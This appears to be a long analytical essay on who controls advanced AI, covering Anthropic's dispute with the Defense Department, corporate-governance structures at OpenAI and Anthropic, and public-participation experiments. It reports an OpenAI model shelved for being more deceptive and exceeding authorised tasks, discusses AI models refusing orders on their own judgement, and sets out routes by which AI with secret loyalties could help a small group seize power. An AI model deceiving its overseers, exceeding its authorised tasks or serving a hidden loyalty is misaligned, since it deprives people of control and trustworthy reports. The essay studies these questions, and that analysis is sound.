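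A second court disagreed on 25 September, under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that two of the three appeal judges thought it reasonable to exclude a system that might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever its maker's motives. They saw the exclusion as the result of a disagreement over a contract term rather than a punishment for speech. Their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had examined such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem. The dissenting appeal judge thought this second statute also required malicious intent.

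On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

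The dispute counts against a simple reading of Kasy, in which companies maximise profit and governments restrain them. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own account, far more in lost business. Its legal form as a public benefit corporation allows such choices. It may also have gained customers and recruits by refusing, so its motives are hard to separate. An elected government wanted fewer limits on surveillance of its own citizens than a private company did. This case shows why it matters that Kasy doesn't equate democratic control with control by elected officials.

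### Power without other people's cooperation

People who hold power have always needed others to carry out their decisions. Dictators need soldiers and tax collectors, and factory owners need workers. Because those they depend on can refuse, rulers and owners have had to offer them wages, rights or a say in decisions. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators met there and voted down the declaration within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

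The most serious concern about control of AI is that it could let a small group take or keep power without persuading many people. This could happen if AI systems were able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and obeyed whoever ran them. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, described three routes in 2025. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that an army or government later relied on. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

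AI could make a plot harder to expose by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 90%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, because fear and courage both spread, but a smaller group is still easier to keep loyal.

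Those who control AI could also pursue their own interests economically, without a coup. Owners who don't need workers have less reason to share income with them, and strikes put little pressure on such owners. Kasy relies on workers' leverage, along with boycotts, lawsuits and bad publicity, to change what companies do. The case for choosing the most productive technology and compensating the losers also depends on a legislature still being able to make the winners pay.

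One reply is that AI isn't reliable enough to replace an army or a civil service. Amodei himself made this argument about weapons, but it weakens as the systems improve. A better reply is that several companies and at least two countries build very capable systems, so anyone who misused one would face opponents who have their own. This protects countries from one another better than it protects citizens from a government that controls most of the AI within its borders, and that protection would fail if one developer got far enough ahead.

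Those who control AI may depend for longer on the people who build and run its physical infrastructure. Thousands of people in many countries make and maintain the chips, power stations and cables that AI needs. In Kasy's theory, control of these resources is a source of power. By the same reasoning, the people who operate them can interrupt that power. How long they could do so depends on how quickly machines take over their jobs too.

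AI systems might also refuse to help someone seize power. Anthropic's principles for Claude state that seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and they direct the model to refuse to help with illegitimate ones, even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, this restores part of the check that soldiers once provided. However, a company that can train a model to refuse can also train it to comply, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. A model that refuses on its own judgement may also wrongly refuse to help with a legitimate defence.

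The appeals court treated the possibility of refusal as a good reason to exclude Claude from military systems. A demand for "all lawful uses" is compatible in principle with software that rejects unlawful orders, but someone has to decide quickly whether an order is lawful, and the Defense Department did not want its supplier to have any part in that decision.

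## Can a company's promise to benefit humanity bind it?

Anthropic lost business by keeping its two limits on military uses of Claude. Its legal form allowed its directors to accept that loss, but it would also have allowed them to drop the limits. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns. Both are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law largely determines how far their promises bind them.

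### What Delaware law requires

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that no Delaware court has done so either, so directors could give profit a third or a fifth of the weight.

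Suppose a company could add a feature to its chatbot that would earn $300 million a year, but its researchers expect the feature to make some lonely users more dependent. One board might release it, reasoning that the revenue will pay for safer models, while another might shelve it. A court would probably uphold either decision, because it would ask only whether the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a conclusion that some person of sound judgement could approve. Even directors who failed this test would usually owe no damages unless they had a personal conflict.

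Hardly anyone can bring such a case. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so the lonely users couldn't sue. Only stockholders can, and in an unlisted company they must own at least 2% of the shares. Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and 2% of that is $30 billion. The statute lowers the threshold for listed companies to a stake worth $2 million. Listing will make it much easier to sue Anthropic, but most of the people who gain that right will have bought shares to make money.

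Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a public benefit corporation's legal form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The directors apply the public interest standard to themselves, whereas under American broadcasting law, which was just as vague, a regulator applied it to other people's stations.

### How OpenAI's mission changed

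American charities state their mission each year on a public tax form. On its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form, filed in late 2025, uses the current wording, that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In February 2026, a scholar of nonprofit accountability concluded in The Conversation that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

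The missing words are weaker evidence than they seem, because the old wording had restrained OpenAI so little. Fried and Reiter recount that in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and dropped "unconstrained" from its public mission statement. The word stayed on the tax form for several more years, during which Microsoft committed up to $13 billion in return for a share of the profits.

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit that controlled it would own shares in the business but no longer control it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had legal authority over the change. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its proposal to end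 the nonprofit's control.

The restructuring that followed in October 2025 removed the profit cap and turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The scholar in The Conversation thought the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. That is true of its claim on profits but not of its votes, because the attorneys general obtained these commitments:

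- The Foundation appoints every director of the company. Other investors can remove a few of them with a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation can choose the replacements.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits.
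- The head of that committee can't sit on the company's board, and most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

These are the most specific legal duties that any leading AI company has attached to its mission. OpenAI dropped "safely" from a form that bound nobody and, at about the same time, accepted a rule that prevents investors from influencing safety decisions.

The rule still has gaps. When directors decide a safety question, they must consult a mission that no longer mentions safety. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. If they neglect the mission, the attorneys general can intervene, but Fried and Reiter doubt that state officials will have the will, the means or the political strength. The officials have shown that they can block a restructuring, but judging whether a particular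 model is safe enough to release would be much harder for them.

### Musk's suit

Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its original promise in court. In 2024 he sued his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken a founding agreement. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August. It failed in May 2026 because he was found to have sued too late.

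No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's mission binds it. On appeal, Musk would first have to show that he sued in time. If he succeeded, the appeals court would ordinarily send the rest of the case back for a decision, so a ruling on the mission could be years away.

Time limits on lawsuits are useful because memories fade and people need to rely on settled arrangements, but they suit a broken contract better than a mission that changes in stages. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, released ChatGPT in 2022 and removed the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sued at the start would have struggled to show that anything had gone wrong, but waiting for proof risked missing the deadline. Musk also owns a competing AI company, so he had reasons to sue that were unrelated to benefiting humanity, and few people without such reasons could have afforded the case.

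### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the accountability problem by giving a trust run by outsiders power over its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the trust's legal advisers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees now elect a majority of the board. They have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

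Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

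The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to rely on the directors they elect, and they have been slow to elect them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in early October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left the trust without a majority, since it and the stockholders had each chosen three directors and the chief executive broke ties.

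Stockholders can also remove the trust. Fried and Reiter quote its legal advisers, who in 2023 described a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required share rises over time, but Anthropic had not published the figure. Fried and Reiter, who call this a "kill switch", expect investors to use it only if the trust's directors behave unreasonably, because dismissing the trustees during a real danger would look terrible. The threat alone may make directors cautious.

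In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected a stock market listing to reduce the founders' influence over this switch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, describes a plan that would increase it. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single new share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. It has no claim on profits, and new shares can't dilute it. The public will buy Class A shares, whose holders will together have at most 49.9% of those votes.

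If the failsafe counts votes in the ordinary way, outside investors can no longer reach a majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz reads the filing as moving the power to overrule the trust from investors to the founders and employees together. Employees will receive another special class of shares, which carries votes only on limited matters.

Whether that makes the promise stronger depends on the founders. Anthropic says they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the expected valuation, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. That would leave each with about $4 billion, so unlike the trustees, they have a financial interest in the company. Their control ends once the group has had fewer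 than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date, so its importance should grow as the founders leave.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Trustees like Anthropic's and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation are mission guardians, people whom investors did not appoint and who may put a company's mission before its profit. Fried and Reiter argue that nobody can give such people a reliable incentive to do their job. A company can pay its managers in shares because the share price shows roughly whether they have made money, but nothing comparable shows whether guardians have benefited humanity. Nor can anyone outside replace a guardian who misjudges the mission, the way investors can replace a director who loses money.

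Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little. Guardians need investors' money and the cooperation of business partners, founders and employees who own shares, so they will tend to give in to these groups. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but think guardians may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody, they may act rashly and harm both investors and the mission.

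Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave nine of the eleven board seats to independent directors who chose their own successors. Those directors looked after the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever ran the business. The two sides kept their disputes private for twenty years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

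In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because they did not want the ice cream sold in the occupied territories. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings, and Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. The next year Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the manufacturer permanent rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, so he can sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories despite the directors' decision.

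This account needs some qualification. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers, and Unilever published disappointing results around the time its shares fell. The directors also won some concessions, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds, though the two sides were soon in court over whether Unilever had kept its commitments. The directors lost the main dispute because Unilever still had the power to transfer the rights. One could conclude that they had too much power, or that they had too little to win the disputes they could start.

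The other example is OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors, who fully controlled the business, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, and press reports suggested that safety worries played a part. When an executive objected that the directors could not let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had opposed him were leaving the board. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

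Fried and Reiter count this as guardians doing too much, but it supports the ordinary criticism equally well. The directors had all the legal power they needed and still could not replace one executive. They needed the staff's cooperation, and many of the staff stood to gain financially from the company's growth. Refusing to cooperate can limit a ruler's power, as when soldiers refuse to carry out a coup, but here it protected the company from the board meant to uphold its mission.

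Two failures are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter admit that the first followed two quiet decades. They also explain why some better-known companies under charitable control have avoided such conflicts. A trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that pays for medical research controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both need their companies to make money, which gives them a reason to agree with investors that a guardian lacks if its mission is to protect people from the company's product.

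### Does the structure change what companies do?

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the same companies with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, concludes that the companies come to behave alike despite their different legal structures, all "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising money regardless of their charters.

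Anthropic's finances partly support this explanation. Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has $131 billion in hand, so it is not about to run out of money. But he also estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it can meet those commitments only by growing very fast. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one as good. Fried and Reiter attribute this change to competition.

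The Defense Department dispute is harder to fit into Lévesque's conclusion, because Anthropic chose to lose a large customer. She could answer that the company's reputation was worth more than the contract. But if every costly decision can be explained as an investment in reputation, no evidence could count against her claim that financial interests always prevail, and the claim would have little content.

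Both accounts predict that a company with guardians will follow its financial interest most of the time, but they differ about the exceptions. If the legal structure makes no difference, an ordinary corporation and a company with guardians should make the same choice given the same opportunity. If Fried and Reiter are right, the company with guardians should occasionally do something that costs its investors heavily, and it may go badly. One could test this by comparing how companies with different structures respond to the same customer demand or the same dangerous test result. A single refusal can't settle the question, because Anthropic's founders might have turned down the Defense Department under an ordinary charter too.

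Knowing who made each decision would help show whether the structure matters. If OpenAI's safety committee stopped a model that the managers wanted to release, that would be strong evidence that it does. If the managers withdrew the model themselves, the structure might have been irrelevant, or they might have acted because they expected the committee to object. Outsiders seldom learn who decided or why. Guardians' successes are also less visible than their failures, as when newspapers covered Ben & Jerry's directors for the boycott but hardly at all for the factory.

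OpenAI may have chosen safety over revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

A company that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over the safety of its products, and businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Suppose that releasing the model in October would have brought in an extra $1 billion, with a one in ten chance of an accident that cost the company $15 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, so waiting would have been the more profitable choice.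 If the accident would have cost only $4 billion, the expected loss is $400 million, and shelving the model would have sacrificed $600 million for the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which case is closer to the truth.

The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision does show that OpenAI's standards can stop a planned release. It would be better evidence that the mission binds the company if customers had wanted the model and its risks had fallen on other people, as with a system unusually good at helping strangers design a pathogen. OpenAI would then have gained from the sales and borne only part of the damage.

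### Lawsuits from opposite directions

Two groups of outsiders sued the AI companies in the autumn of 2026, and neither based its case on the companies' missions. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported.

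Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. It generally doesn't punish companies that reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers will need to show that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement. Saying in public that everyone should slow down is not the same as promising a rival to do it, but the companies can't be sure how a court will rule. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

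The suit puts pressure on joint restraint by competing companies, which is probably the kind that would do the most good. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies can achieve little by giving up a dangerous project, because competitors will take it over. Mowshowitz sees a similar view in Anthropic's filing, under which the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. Delaware law lets a board sacrifice its own stockholders' profits for humanity, but it doesn't let the board agree with competitors to restrict the market.

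On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoting warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

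This approach avoids the difficulties that Musk met, because the nonprofits don't have to prove that anyone broke a founding promise and can sue a company that never made one. But to halt development, a judge would have to compare the risks of the next models with the medical and scientific benefits that people would lose, and officials and experts have often got such forecasts wrong. A leader's warning that a technology could be catastrophic is evidence that the danger deserves attention, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is or whether stopping five companies would reduce it.

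The suit could also make companies less candid about risks. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. If plaintiffs can use such warnings to try to shut a company down, its lawyers will want fewer of them, and the public will have less information for judging whether the company is keeping its promise.

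## Can the public decide what counts as beneficial?

The nonprofits that sued in San Francisco want a judge to decide, on everyone's behalf, whether the next AI models are worth their risks. The people who will live with the results could decide instead. The best argument for this is that benefit depends on how gains and losses are weighed, as well as on facts. In the economy of ten people, economists could estimate how each kind of AI would change each person's income, but choosing between A, B and C also required a view on how much a worker's gain should count against an owner's loss. Although an economist knows more than a bus driver about the incomes, her training doesn't make her view on how to weigh them any better than his. Moral philosophers, who have thought about that question the longest, still disagree.

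### Kasy's proposals

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that the people an AI system affects should have a say over its objective. He doesn't think the complexity of AI is an obstacle because, in his view, different algorithms give roughly the same predictions on the same problem, and most social problems come from the decision the system makes, not from the algorithm. A bank's customers, for example, can debate whether it should lend only to the people most likely to repay, or accept some losses to serve poor districts, without knowing how its software works.

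He described two steps in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre at the City University of New York. The law would first require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. For instance, Facebook might have to state that it maximises ad clicks. The people affected would then debate the objective and could change it.

Kasy suggests two ways of organising the second step. One is sortition, choosing people at random, as courts choose juries. A representative group would meet regularly, hear evidence, debate and decide. The other is liquid democracy, in which people can vote on every question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. They can limit the delegation to one subject and withdraw it at any time.

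Liquid democracy can concentrate power quickly. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters is deciding what its police patrol software should aim for, and 5,100 of them delegate their votes to the same popular councillor. She then decides the matter alone. Her supporters could withdraw their votes, but they would first have to notice how she was using them.

Kasy would use these methods in workplaces, schools and police departments as well as in national politics, and he expects local questions to divide people less along party lines. But local control has a limit. Parents and teachers could decide what a school's software should reward, but the school probably bought that software from a company that built it on someone else's model. That model affects nearly everyone, so the people affected are too numerous to meet as a group.

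Kasy also wants more than what he calls a "mere consulting role". An organisation can ignore the views it gathers in a consultation, but a binding decision takes effect unless some specified body overrules it. Germany already gives employees binding power over some workplace technology. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the employees' elected works council before introducing equipment that monitors staff. If they can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This right doesn't let employees choose the company's aims.

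### A vote on how to share money

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested whether an AI system could find a policy that most people would vote for. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal amounts, which were usually smaller. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players.

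Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, and the three others each put in both of their two coins. The 11 coins become 17.6. Sharing them equally gives each player 4.4. A libertarian rule returns 1.6 times whatever each person put in, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule divides the total according to the proportion of their own coins that each player put in, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. She then loses by investing any amount, because even if she put in all ten coins she would get back only 6.4. In the experiment, rich players held back under this rule, which left less for everyone.

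The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, including how they voted. A learning system then tested rules on these imitation players until it found one that won many votes. This rule mostly rewards people for the proportion they put in, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

Real players then tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted between them. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal sharing, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It also won 63% against human referees, who had been trained by the researchers and were paid £2 for each vote they won. In the most unequal groups, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule.

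The players' votes were binding, because each rule's chance of governing the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. But the game lasted about half an hour and affected only four people, who could all see its effects. Koster and colleagues say that their results don't support letting AI systems make policy. Even in a game this simple, nearly half the voters preferred the strongest rival, so the majority vote chose a rule without producing agreement.

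### Statements that groups can accept

Voting alone doesn't give people a chance to change each other's minds. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and meant to give them that chance. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

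The study had 5,734 participants, some of them in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The AI presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did, but did not differ significantly in how well it included the minority's. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups that discussed the question without a mediator.

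A preference of 56% is modest, and the AI's main advantage may be speed, since it takes seconds and a human mediator takes several minutes. A group can also agree on a statement without settling the question. For example, people who disagree about the voting age might all accept that schools should teach more about politics. Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment, so no authority had to respond to the statements.

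### A constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, were the first to train a language model on principles that members of the public had written. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used a website called Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own, casting 38,252 votes in total. Moderators reduced the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training couldn't satisfy.

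The researchers sorted voters into two groups by similarity of opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group contains two thirds of the voters. A rule that everyone in that group supports, along with 65% of the smaller group, has 88% support overall but scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65. A rule that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second rule would have gone into the constitution, even though the first had more support overall.

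About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

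These differences fit the principles, but Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure whether either model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained in this way follows a particular principle. The exercise also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, even though the need to weigh them against each other was the reason for asking the public. Participants said that answers should be accessible and balanced, but not which matters more when a balanced answer is too long for some readers.

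The exercise was a consultation, since Anthropic kept control of what went into its products. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

### OpenAI's survey

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. They differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

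The 80% is hard to interpret. The model that applied the Spec had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have matched the participants even where the Spec was unclear.

OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes and decided which to accept. They clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports. They did not adopt changes that would have allowed erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people.

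OpenAI had a reasonable argument for holding back. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, and a single persuasive message to one voter looks harmless, but a million such messages, each tailored to its reader, could distort an election. However, staff made this argument after the survey ended and didn't put it to the participants. If they had, the participants might have changed their minds, and OpenAI would have learned whether it was overruling the public's considered view or only its first reaction.

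*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants had given for a good answer. The criteria often conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no religious commentary, and others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views. In a test with 982 people, answers that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%.

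Publishing the disagreements lets outsiders check how the company condensed them, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. Hitzig and colleagues point out that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that public feedback of this kind will "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A consultation can inform the people in control, but by itself it doesn't change who has control.

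### Panels and citizens' assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project has since begun running its surveys regularly. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds that year, which asked more than 6,000 people in 70 countries how they used AI and whether they trusted it. Repeated rounds can show how opinion changes, which a single survey can't. But no company or government has to act on the answers, and the project acknowledges in *Democracy and AI* that oversight of AI exists in principle while "usable leverage remains limited".

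Citizens' assemblies involve far fewer people, but for longer. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents produced 20 proposals on AI, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly. The proposals are purely advisory, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers them as a "compass for policymakers".

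Kasy's example of a successful assembly is Ireland, where randomly selected citizens discussed same-sex marriage and abortion and recommended liberalising the law on both. His account simplifies a little, since politicians made up a third of the body that considered marriage. Neither body could change the law. The government put the questions to binding referendums, and voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the end of the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018.

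The Irish parliament's AI committee made a citizens' assembly on AI one of the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and recommended one again in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair urges the government to act. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent assembly for Britain.

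A permanent assembly could check what happened to its advice. *AI and democratic publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on random selection and short deliberations instead of the lasting groups through which citizens influence events. A trade union or a patients' group can still complain a year after a temporary panel has reported and disbanded, if nothing has changed.

Consultation can work when the organisation that asks has reasons to listen. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States revised the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney. The old algorithm considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and ignored urgency. After rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised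 it. The process took 20 years. The people running the system wanted patients and doctors to trust it, and unlike an AI company, they had no competitor who might gain from the delay.

An AI company could promise to follow an assembly's decisions, but if only the company could enforce that promise, it would have the same weakness as a mission statement. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an attorney general, would need the power to make it comply.

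### Who takes part and who writes the questions

Any sample leaves people out. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot studies without this screen had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 people in about 70 countries in one round, or about 14 per country. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but a sample of 14 has a margin of about 26 points, which is too large to describe opinion in any one country.

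Small assemblies also miss minorities by chance. If 5% of a population has some disability, a random group of 40 will include nobody who has it about 13% of the time. Organisers can reserve places by age, sex or region, and can pay people who couldn't otherwise afford to attend, but they can't reserve places for every characteristic that might matter. Still, assemblies should be compared with the people who decide now, and a thousand imperfectly chosen people are more varied than the staff of one AI company.

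Framing is a more serious problem, because whoever writes the questions limits the answers. OpenAI chose the prompts in its survey. Anthropic let participants write their own statements, which is better, but they were still writing rules for a chatbot that Anthropic had decided to build. Neither company asked whether it should automate a profession or how fast it should release new models.

In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that ten teams OpenAI had funded to design "democratic inputs" shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage forms of participation that begin outside the industry. An independent body could set the questions, as the Irish parliament did for its assemblies. Kasy's disclosure rule would also help, because citizens can't ask whether an objective is right until they know what it is. Politicians, who have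 interests too, would then frame the questions, but voters can remove them.

### Majorities and minorities

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of rule by the majority. The scoring method answers part of this objection, since a rule that divided the two opinion groups would usually fail. But it protects only groups that the software detects from voting patterns, so deaf users scattered across both groups would have no special protection. Changing the method would not get around the problem, because Arrow's theorem implies that any method of combining votes has to give up something, and someone has to choose the method.

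The investment game shows that a minority can be safe without special rules when the majority depends on its contributions. Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. The rich players stopped contributing, which left less for everyone to share. Real players preferred the first AI's rule, which won 57% of the vote.

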